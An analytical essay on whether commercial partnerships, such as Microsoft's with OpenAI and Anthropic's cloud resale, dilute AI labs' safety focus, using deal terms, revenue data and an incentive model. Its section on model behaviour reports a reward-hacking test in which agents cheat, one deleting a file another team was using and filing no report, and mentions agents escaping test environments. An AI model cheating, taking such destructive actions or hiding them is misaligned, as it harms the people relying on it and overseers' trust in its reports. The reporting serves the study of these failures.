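# Do commercial partnerships dilute an AI lab's safety focus?

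## How a lab's models come to run inside other companies' products

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. These companies describe safety as central to what they do. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, includes it in its legal charter. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's application to sell shares to the public, gives its purpose as responsibly building and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

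AI labs also license their models to other companies. A commercial partnership here means a lasting agreement under which another company sells a lab's model or builds it into its own products. Critics fear that such agreements draw a lab's staff, computing power and attention away from preventing harm. Defenders answer that the agreements fund safety work and bring its results to more users. Both claims depend on details that outsiders often overlook, such as who runs the model, who collects the money and who owes what to whom.

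### What a lab sells, and by which routes

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which computers use to turn a request into text, code or images. Labs seldom hand over the weights of their best models. Instead, they sell access to the models, either by monthly subscription or by metering the amount of text that goes in and comes out. Metered use mostly runs through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. It brings in most of Anthropic's revenue, earning about $3.8 billion in 2025 compared with $789 million from subscriptions, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), a Chinese report on a leaked draft of the company's share prospectus.

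A lab's models reach users by four routes. The table shows how control is usually divided on each, but individual contracts vary, especially on where the model runs and who may keep the data.

| Route | Who runs the model | Who bills the user | Who can change the settings | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own app and API | The lab, largely on rented computers | The lab | The lab; developers on the API add their own instructions | The lab |
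| Cloud resale | Usually the cloud provider | The cloud provider, which keeps a fee | The lab trains the model; the provider can add filters; the customer adds instructions | The provider, for a given customer; the lab, by withdrawing the model |
| Integration into another firm's software | The lab or a cloud provider | The downstream firm, which pays for the model | The downstream firm, within the lab's usage rules | The downstream firm, by changing supplier; the lab, by ending access |
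| Technology licence | The partner | The partner | The partner, within the licence | The partner; the lab only where the licence allows it |

In direct sales, the lab sells access to its model to the customer itself, although the model usually runs on computers owned by a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. In cloud resale, the cloud provider offers the model in its own marketplace. Developers can get Claude through Anthropic's API or, according to Sacra's company profile, through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. A bank that already rents computing from Amazon can add Claude to the same bill without negotiating with a new supplier.

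With integration, a downstream firm builds the model into its own product, such as an office suite, a coding tool, or a phone assistant. The user may not know which lab made the model. The firm writes the standing instructions sent with every request, chooses the model version, and can switch to a competitor's model for a better price. The lab has leverage over the firm because it controls access to the model. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to Claude with a few days' notice, amid press reports that OpenAI was about to buy the firm.

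A technology licence gives the partner the most control because it grants rights in the model itself. The partner can run the model on its own machines and build on it without asking each time. A lab that serves requests through an API can stop answering them, but once a partner holds a licensed copy, the lab has to rely on the contract. The most important contract of this kind is between OpenAI and Microsoft.

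### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI began as a nonprofit but had just set up a for-profit arm, because training large models cost more than donors were likely to give. In 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Microsoft announced a further investment, reportedly of $10 billion. It built OpenAI's models into its search engine, office programs and coding tools, and resold them to other companies through Azure, its cloud service.

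Under an early term of the deal, Microsoft's licence did not extend to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The deal therefore had a built-in end, and OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had no shareholders to answer to, was to decide when the company had reached that point.

The two companies rewrote the agreement on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Microsoft held about 27% of the new corporation. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing orders. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran to 2032 and covered models built after AGI.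 If OpenAI declared it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Until the panel did so, Microsoft kept its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's API through Azure.

That exclusivity lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again. Under the terms Microsoft published, OpenAI can serve all its products to customers on any cloud. Azure remains the primary cloud and gets new products first, unless Microsoft cannot or will not support what they need. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is now non-exclusive. PPC Land explains that OpenAI can therefore grant comparable rights to other companies. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds before the amendment.

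Microsoft also no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft through 2030, up to an undisclosed total, at an unchanged rate of 20% according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* describes these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." The relationship is therefore less exclusive, since OpenAI may take its models to Microsoft's competitors, but it is also harder to interrupt, since reaching AGI would no longer stop the payments or put the resulting models beyond Microsoft's licence.

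OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) notes that this is more than Microsoft earned in the quarter from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices. The figure covers all of Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI, and *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026) notes that the details remain vague. It therefore doesn't show how much came from the revenue share or how many people use OpenAI's models inside Microsoft's products.

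### Claude in Microsoft's office software, and Apple's two suppliers

By then Microsoft had become a customer of OpenAI's main competitor. On 24 September 2025 it added Claude to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and its other office programs. Claude first appeared in a research agent and in Copilot Studio, a tool companies use to build their own agents. OpenAI's models remained the default, and a customer's administrator had to turn Claude on.

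In a wider deal in November 2025, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Azure. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chip maker Nvidia up to $10 billion. Claude also went on sale in Microsoft's cloud marketplace. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft had grown to $44.9 billion a year later. The relationship had started with Claude as one more option in a menu. Within fourteen months, each company was buying from and selling to the other, and Microsoft was also a shareholder in Anthropic.

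Apple used the models of its two suppliers in different ways. In June 2024 it announced that Siri, its voice assistant, would ask users for permission to send some questions to ChatGPT, so they could see where the answers came from. The feature reached iPhones that December. Press reports at the time said that neither company was paying the other; Apple gained an ability it lacked, and OpenAI got its product onto a very large number of phones.

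The multi-year agreement that Apple and Google announced in January 2026 is closer to a technology licence. Google's Gemini models and cloud technology form the basis for the next generation of Apple's own models, including those behind a new Siri. Apple said that its AI features would continue to run on its devices and its own private servers. The joint announcement did not include a price, but Bloomberg had earlier reported a figure of about $1 billion a year. Apple also said that its arrangement with OpenAI remained in place. Apple's software would thus rely on both labs' models, but only OpenAI's would be named to users when it provided an answer.

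### How much of Anthropic's business runs through partners

Most labs keep the economics of these deals private, but Anthropic's became public because it decided to list its shares. It submitted a confidential draft to the US securities regulator on 1 June 2026. Reuters obtained a copy and reported on it at the end of September. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and an amended version a week later.

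The table shows total revenue and the share of sales that went through cloud marketplaces. The revenue figures come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. The shares for 2023 to 2025 come from Reuters, as relayed by 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn. The 2026 share comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). The last column is total revenue multiplied by the marketplace share.

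| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share through cloud marketplaces | Approximate sales through them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $4.5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 47% | $2.16 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion |

McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, applies the 48% to January through September. But the accounts in the October filing stopped at the end of June, so the figure very probably covers only the first half of the year. The series also has a small break, because the figures up to 2025 count Amazon and Google, while Microsoft was on the list of resellers throughout 2026.

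Cloud resale grew from a sideline to almost half of Anthropic's business in two years, and then its share nearly stopped rising. In the first half of 2026, direct sales grew about as fast as sales through cloud providers. Revenue therefore surged in both channels, which matters when judging whether a change in the company's behaviour came from its partnerships or from its growth. The 48% figure also leaves out some partnerships, because a software firm that buys Claude directly from Anthropic and builds it into a product counts as a direct customer.

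Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in distribution fees in 2025, or some 16 cents for each dollar sold through their clouds. If that rate held, the fees for the first half of 2026 would be around $1.25 billion. Anthropic books the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud's cut as a marketing expense because it considers itself the "principal" in the sale, the party that sets the price and is responsible for the service. OpenAI has told its investors that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic's position also bears on responsibility, because by Anthropic's own account a customer who buys Claude from Amazon is still buying a service that Anthropic provides.

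### Amazon and Google as investors, suppliers and competitors

Unlike ordinary resellers, which only take a margin, Amazon and Google also own part of Anthropic, rent it the computers it uses to train and run Claude, and develop competing AI models.

Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023. By 30 June 2026, EconoTimes reports, it had put in $8 billion in notes convertible into shares and $10 billion in non-voting preferred stock, with another $15 billion still available to Anthropic under a financing facility. *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its holding at $190.4 billion in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had already booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on the holding in the first quarter of that year. The holding is worth far more to Amazon than the 2025 fee income from both clouds combined, and Amazon's strongest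 financial interest is in the value of Anthropic as a company.

Google has an option to buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the public offering price. These would be Class N shares, which carry no vote and belong mainly to Anthropic's business partners. A term in the prospectus exhibits bears more directly on how Anthropic runs its business, because it lets Google make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a similar deal with Amazon from April 2026, with $5 billion paid at once and up to $20 billion more on milestones, though these may not be tied to revenue.

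Much larger sums go from Anthropic to the cloud providers. It has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon (from May 2026 to April 2036) and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Sean notes that Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as the providers deliver it.

Even so, the three resellers account for less than a third of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases. These total about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $17 billion. A good part of the remainder pays for Google-designed chips outside the cloud contract and for capacity at SpaceX, which is not listed among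 the clouds that resell Claude. SiliconANGLE (2026) put the SpaceX bill at $1.25 billion a month through 2029. Anthropic would need computing on something like this scale to stay at the frontier even if it sold every subscription and API call itself. Its obligations to suppliers and its dependence on distributors are separate pressures, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both suppliers and distributors.

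The overlap still gives the cloud companies unusual knowledge of Anthropic's business and influence over it. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic presented the three clouds as an advantage because their sales forces reach customers it could not easily reach alone, but it also warned investors of possible conflicts of interest. The cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which could influence how much computing power they allot to it and how hard they promote its models. They also collect payments from its customers. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, 60% of it due through Amazon and Google, up from 42% a year earlier.

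The downstream firms have made no commitments of comparable length. Most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) argues that this mismatch threatens the company's margins if demand slows. Two customers, whom Anthropic does not name, each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025. Revenue has since become less concentrated. McEachran reports that in 2026 no single customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue, and the five largest together accounted for about a quarter.

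## What it would mean for safety focus to be diluted

Safety focus here means the resources and decision-making authority a lab gives to preventing harm from its models, and the sacrifices it is willing to make for that purpose. A partnership dilutes that focus if it leaves the lab with less than it would have had otherwise. Owing a cloud company billions of dollars does not by itself show dilution, because the lab may still work as hard at preventing harm as it did before.

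The definition leaves out what a lab's leaders say about safety. Seven experts graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index found that reassuring public messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

### Four measures

The most obvious measure of dilution is resources, meaning staff, money, computing power and time for testing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that serving customers, building stronger models and making models safer all compete for the same chips. Staff numbers alone can therefore mislead, because a lab could hire more safety researchers and still get less research done if they have to wait longer for computers. Safety research is also hard to tell apart from capability research, which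 aims to make models more powerful, and some legitimate safety work makes models both safer and more powerful.

Authority over releases means who can delay or stop a model, and who can overrule them. At OpenAI, a board committee led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has the final say on new models, according to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news item. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. The institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. An unused veto is hard to interpret, since the models may have been ready or the committee may have been timid.

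We can only see whether a lab will make sacrifices for safety when safety requires them. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. That refusal is better evidence of its priorities than any number of precautions that required little sacrifice.

The last measure is control over how customers use the model. A lab that can't see or limit that use has trouble turning its other efforts into protection. When interviewers pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the model. He maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had kept the final decision.

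So a company can do well on willingness to bear costs and badly on control, even when dealing with the same kind of customer. Combining the four measures into one score would hide this difference. Anyone who claims that a partnership diluted a lab's safety focus should specify which of the four fell.

### A smaller share of a larger lab

Even a single measure, such as safety staffing, can support opposite conclusions, depending on whether it is counted in people or as a share of all staff. Suppose a lab has 200 staff, 60 of whom work on safety. It signs a large partnership and grows to 2,000 people, with 240 on safety. Without the partnership, it would have grown to only 400, with 100 on safety.

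| | Total staff | Safety staff | Safety share | Other staff per safety employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 60 | 30% | 2.3 |
| Later, with the partnership | 2,000 | 240 | 12% | 7.3 |
| Later, without it | 400 | 100 | 25% | 3.0 |

Testing for dilution, as defined here, means comparing the bottom two rows of the table. A defender of the partnership could correctly say that it more than doubles the number of safety staff, from 100 to 240, and a critic could correctly say that it cuts their share of the company by about half, from 25% to 12%.

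The headcount matters most for problems that stay the same size as the company grows. Developing a method to detect whether a model is hiding its aims takes a certain amount of research, and the method can then protect every copy of the model. A team of 240 will probably develop one sooner than a team of 100.

The share matters for work that grows with the company. Every new product, model version and large customer needs testing and review, and in the partnered lab each safety employee has more than seven colleagues producing work to check. To keep the 25% share, the lab would need 500 safety staff. The share probably also affects internal arguments over computing power and deadlines. If many of the other 1,760 people are making the models more powerful, the danger may grow faster than a larger safety team can reduce it.

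The same question applies to computing power, which grows faster. In Gan's baseline scenario, a lab's computing doubles every six months, so the lab could cut its safety share from 10% to 5% over that time and still have as much computing for safety as before. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing it had secured to date to controlling very advanced AI. That was a fixed amount, which would shrink as a share as the company grew. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues instead called in 2024 for a share, at least a third of AI research budgets, to go to safety and ethical use, so the amount would rise with spending.

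How much a smaller safety share hurts depends on how research turns into knowledge, which nobody has measured well. Gan's model assumes that safety learning depends on the share of computing, and that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing, for example because the lab learns from studying models already in use. Under those assumptions, doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and the same formula implies that halving it would slow learning by about 15%. The example shows that halving the share need not halve the protection, but Gan chose these values for a worked scenario, and they are not estimates.

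### Different work under the same name

The 240 safety staff may also be doing different work from the original 60. Companies often use "safety" for two kinds of work. Product safety work aims to prevent everyday harms from using a product, such as bad advice, toxic output and data leaks. Catastrophic risk work aims to prevent very large harms, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control over AI.

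Suppose that 180 of the 240 safety staff work for the partner's customers, blocking offensive answers and protecting documents. That leaves 60 on catastrophic risk. If 70 of the smaller lab's 100 safety staff would have worked on it, the partnership has more than doubled the safety department but cut the catastrophic-risk team by ten. The headcount and share in the table would not show this cut.

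Outside assessors often rate a lab's work on current harms separately from its preparation for extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B- for current harms and a D+ for existential safety. OpenAI got a C and a D+, and Google DeepMind got a C and a D. The gap suggests that reasonable work on current harms doesn't automatically lead to good preparation for extreme risks, though it can't show that one kind of work displaced the other.

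Published research offers mixed evidence on whether product work displaces other safety research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that papers seeking to understand models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Work on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%, and the most theoretical branch, agent foundations, almost disappeared. The paper connects the shift with the deployment of chat models. But some of the work that grew, such as threat modelling, can concern catastrophes as well as everyday misuse. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which looked at companies' publications up to March 2025, found that they concentrated on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals people intend) and testing, and consistently paid little attention to risks that appear after deployment. This counts against the idea that product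 work had crowded out everything else, although product safety teams may simply publish less.

### Why before and after isn't enough

In the invented example, the safety share fell from 30% to 12%, a drop of 18 percentage points. It would have fallen five points anyway, because the lab was going to grow. An observer of a real lab can see only the first two rows of the table and has to guess the third.

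The guess is difficult because much else changes at the same time. Competitors release models. The lab's own products become popular, as Anthropic's did alongside its cloud sales, and serving their users would strain the lab even without resellers. Investors want returns, and two of Anthropic's largest investors, Amazon and Google, are also resellers, so it is hard to tell in which capacity they exert pressure. Governments also intervene. In June 2026, within days of the public release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. Any difference between the company's release decisions before and after that month could therefore reflect the changed political situation as well as its partnerships.

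The Future of Life Institute found that by the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Google and Meta retreated even though they put their models mainly into products they own, so a shared cause seems likelier than pressure from partners such as Anthropic's cloud resellers. Some of the companies pointed to what competitors might do. Partnerships may still have added to the pressure in one or two of the four cases.

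"Without the partnership" is also ambiguous. A lab that turned Microsoft down might sign with Amazon, hire its own sales force, or raise less money and stay small. The example assumed that it would stay small. If the lab had instead reached 2,000 people by selling directly, its safety share might have dropped to 12% without any partner, and the cause would be growth.

### What would point to the partnership itself

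The most direct evidence would be a decision that investigators could trace to a partner. For example, internal emails might show that managers cut a four-week test to one week because a partner had booked a launch event, when neither a competitor's release nor the lab's own products required that date. A contract with penalties for late delivery or a written objection from the testers would strengthen the case. This evidence would cover only one decision, so judging the lab's habits would also require counting the times it made a partner wait until the tests were done.

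If two labs of about the same size face the same competitors and only one signs a partnership, comparing them should cancel out whatever affects both. If the safety share falls by 18 points at the partnered lab and by 5 at the other, the 13-point difference would be the best estimate of the partnership's effect.

Comparing labs is a poor way to isolate the effect of partnerships, because there are few frontier labs and they choose their partnerships. A company already focused on growth is more likely to sign one. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, which makes nearly half its sales through cloud marketplaces, received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, which offers its Grok models through its own social network, received an F. The two companies differ in so many other ways, including their founders' aims, that these grades provide almost no evidence of how resale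 affects safety.

Partnerships begin, change and end on known dates, which can help show whether they affect safety work. Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's API ended in April 2026. If exclusivity had been weakening OpenAI's safety work, one would expect some recovery afterwards, compared with labs whose contracts stayed the same. The comparison would still be hard to interpret. In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI board committee that oversees releases, amid scrutiny of incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments. His appointment or the scrutiny could also explain any improvement that autumn.

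A comparison within one lab avoids some of these problems. When a lab offers the same model in its own app and through a partner, it faces the same competitors, investors and politicians in both cases. Weaker safeguards on the partner's version would therefore be hard to blame on industry conditions, though the two versions may serve different users.

Most of this evidence is internal to companies. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and on survey answers that it can't verify, and it acknowledges that it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Court documents, share prospectuses and whistleblowers are more likely to reveal why a lab made a particular decision.

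### Three awkward cases

Some partners want stricter safeguards than the lab would have chosen. A company selling software to hospitals might refuse to sign until the lab blocks more kinds of medical advice and promises to protect records better. Product safety then improves, but the lab is being paid to improve it, so the change isn't much evidence that the lab is willing to bear costs for safety. The effect on catastrophic-risk work depends on staffing. If the lab hires new people for the hospital project, that work loses no staff. If it moves over the people who were testing whether the model can help make biological weapons, the partnership has diluted its work on catastrophic risk, by the definition used here, while improving everyday safety.

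A lab could instead turn every partner away, keep its 25% share and fall behind. That would avoid dilution, but dilution describes only one lab, and it's not obvious that anyone would be safer. Users would turn to competitors' models, and a strict release committee protects few people if few people use what it approves. If the money ran out, the lab would lose its safety team along with everyone else, so a partnership might have left it with more safety focus. Gan includes a version of this worry in the model by capping the delay to any capability milestone at 12 months, to represent a rival that could overtake the lab.

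Google is an awkward case for a different reason. It owns much of its distribution, so Gemini reaches people through Google's own search engine, phones and office software, where no outside company sets a launch date. Partnerships can't dilute safety focus through these products, but Google's product divisions can push for an early release as hard as any customer. If safety work declined at Google DeepMind in step with safety work at labs that depend on partners, the more likely cause would be the general pressure to sell AI products. The comparison is imperfect because Google also supplies models to Apple and to its cloud customers.

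### Why a model's behaviour is a poor guide

It is difficult to judge a lab's safety focus by how its models behave, as Google's own models show. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of the tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to get a good result instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

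| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Both are Google models, with the same owner and largely the same channels to users. An observer who tested only one of them could conclude that Google neglects safety or that it does fairly well, depending on the model. Anthropic's rate dropped by more than two thirds between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but it would be rash to conclude that the company became three times as committed to safety in between. The estimates are also rough, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

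The ranking also depends on the test. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

A model's behaviour is some evidence of its developer's safety focus. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, concluded that cheating depends heavily on training techniques, "including alignment training, and not just raw capability", according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Alignment training is part of safety staff's work. But a lab can spend heavily on a hard problem and fail, and a small team can find a method that works. It is also impossible to tell from a cheating rate who could have stopped the model's release.

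Gray Swan's commercial position also calls for some caution. Kolter, one of its co-founders, leads the OpenAI committee with the final say on releases, and OpenAI's models took the top places in the cheating test. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It says it pays for the public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Christiano is more favourable to judging labs by results. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is a sensible standard for deciding whether to trust a lab, because outsiders can't inspect its intentions. It is less useful for finding causes, because a 62.8% cheating rate could come from a partner's deadline, a race with a competitor or a mistake in training, and would be equally worrying in each case.

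## The argument that partnerships weaken safety

Anyone who blames a partnership for weaker safety work has to explain how a contract with Microsoft or Amazon would change decisions inside a lab. The case has five premises:

1. A large partnership creates obligations on delivery dates, reliability and capability.
2. Meeting them draws on the same computing power, staff and leadership attention as safety work.
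3. Product results are easier to measure and reward than harm avoided.
4. Dependence on a partner's money gives the partner influence over the lab's choices.
5. The lab's internal rules do not fully offset these pressures.

Together, the premises imply that a partnership makes a lab less focused on safety than it would otherwise be. Even if the partner asks for nothing, the lab may neglect safety work to keep its promises (premises 1 to 3). The partner can also use its money to get what it wants (premise 4). In both cases, the damage occurs only if the lab's rules are too weak to prevent it (premise 5).

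### Premise 1: obligations to deliver

A software company that builds a lab's model into its product makes promises to its own customers, so it needs the service to stay up, a release date for the next model, and assurance that the new model will keep up with competitors' models. Some deals also make funding depend on commercial results, such as the one that lets Google tie part of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets.

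However, a revenue target does not set a release date, and the published terms of the largest deals mainly cover money, computing and sales rights. A partner also has reasons to wait for testing, since its own name is on the product. Customers with no contract can put just as much pressure on a lab. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to its models. Users disliked three versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Revenue still grew by 45% in three months, which suggests how much growth investors had come to expect.

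The critic can reply that a revenue target acts as a deadline whenever the lab can meet it only by releasing a new model. That is plausible, but most contracts are secret, so outsiders can't tell how often it happens. The premise is well supported for reliability but much less so for release dates.

### Premise 2: the same chips, people and attention

Serving a partner's customers uses chips that could run safety experiments, and connecting a model to an office suite takes engineers who could build monitoring tools. If the lab's resources were fixed, every hour and chip spent on the partner would have to come from other work.

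A lab's staff and computing power aren't fixed, because a partnership brings in money that the lab can use to hire people and rent computers, including for safety. In the invented example of the lab that grew to 2,000 people, the partnership more than doubled the number of safety staff.

Partnership revenue can't quickly expand a lab's resources. New data centres take years to build, and a researcher who knows the lab's models well takes a long time to replace. If a partner's traffic doubles next month, the lab has to use chips it already has, and postponing an experiment is easier than making a paying customer wait. Money also does little to free up leaders' attention. A chief executive who spends the week rescuing a partner's product launch can't spend it reading test results. So the premise that partnerships and safety work compete for the same resources holds best over months, and less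 well over several years, when the lab has had time to spend the extra money on staff and machines.

### Premise 3: measured and unmeasured work

A lab can count its sales and its minutes of downtime every week, but not the disasters that a safety test prevented. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out how an employee with two tasks responds when one is harder to measure than the other. One of their examples was a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to focus on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

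In the model, the employer pays a wage *w* that rises in a straight line with measured performance:

*w = αx + β*

Here *x* is measured performance, *β* is a fixed salary and *α* is the bonus for each unit of *x*. Suppose the employee spends *t*₁ hours on the measured task and *t*₂ on the unmeasured one. Measured performance then equals *t*₁ plus luck. The employee chooses the hours that make this sum as large as possible:

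*αt*₁ *+ β − C(t*₁ *+ t*₂*) − ½rα²σ²*

*C* is the personal cost of working, which depends only on total hours. The last term is an allowance for risk, where *r* is how much the employee dislikes risk and *σ²* is how much luck affects the measurement. The unmeasured hours, *t*₂, appear only in *C*. Moving one hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one therefore earns the employee *α* more and leaves *C* unchanged. Under these assumptions, even a small bonus leads the employee to spend no time on the unmeasured task.

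A fixed salary doesn't do this in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where people enjoy working up to a point. Within that limit, employees don't mind how they divide their time and will do as the employer asks.

For example, an engineer at a lab might be happy to work 40 hours a week. Beyond that, each further hour is $1 more burdensome than the one before, so *C* is half the square of the difference between total hours and 40. On salary alone, the engineer follows the lab's instructions and spends 25 hours on a partner's product and 15 on testing the model for dangerous abilities. The lab then offers $10 for each hour's worth of progress on the product. The engineer now works 50 hours, the point at which another hour would be a $10 burden, and spends them all on the product. Testing stops, but measured output doubles, so managers who look only at that measure would think the bonus was a great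 success.

This example is too bleak, because many people who work at AI labs care about safety for its own sake. Suppose testing is worth $30 an hour to the engineer at first, and that value falls by $2 with each hour spent. The engineer will keep testing until an hour of it is worth less than the bonus.

| Bonus for an hour's product progress | Indifferent engineer: product hours | Indifferent engineer: testing hours | Committed engineer: product hours | Committed engineer: testing hours |
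|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 15 | 25 | 15 |
| $10 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| $20 | 60 | 0 | 55 | 5 |
| $30 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

Commitment slows the shift but doesn't prevent it. These numbers are invented, and a real researcher might refuse to drop a test whatever the reward. Moral motives also affect how an employer should arrange the work. *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) models firms that narrow people's jobs to stop them from gaming the bonus system. The firms have less reason to do this when workers have moral standards of their own.

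Labs also differ from the model in that safety and product work don't always compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general version allows for tasks that help each other, in which case a bonus for the measured task can increase effort on the other one. Training an AI system to follow instructions reliably might work like this. Testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon probably doesn't, since few office customers would notice whether the testing had been done.

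A lab could also split the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong bonuses, and the rest in another, with weaker ones. A separate safety team on fixed salaries follows this advice, and it is a good solution for an engineer who would otherwise have to divide time between the two kinds of work. But whoever divides chips and staff between the two teams still faces the same problem. If partners and investors judge the chief executive by sales, the chief executive has an incentive to favor the team that produces them.

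Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of home remodelling suggests that a partner's deadline does most harm when quality is hard to measure. Homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a rushed builder would sacrifice courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to measure. Commercial clients can specify and check quality, so they offer such bonuses more often. By the same reasoning, a delivery bonus in an AI contract is less dangerous if both sides can check the model's safety before any payment is made.

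Some evidence for the theory comes from outside AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which used their own salespeople in some districts and independent agents in others. The best predictor of using in-house staff was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales, as the model implies. However, selling electronics is very different from AI research, and we can't use this evidence to estimate how large the effect would be in a lab.

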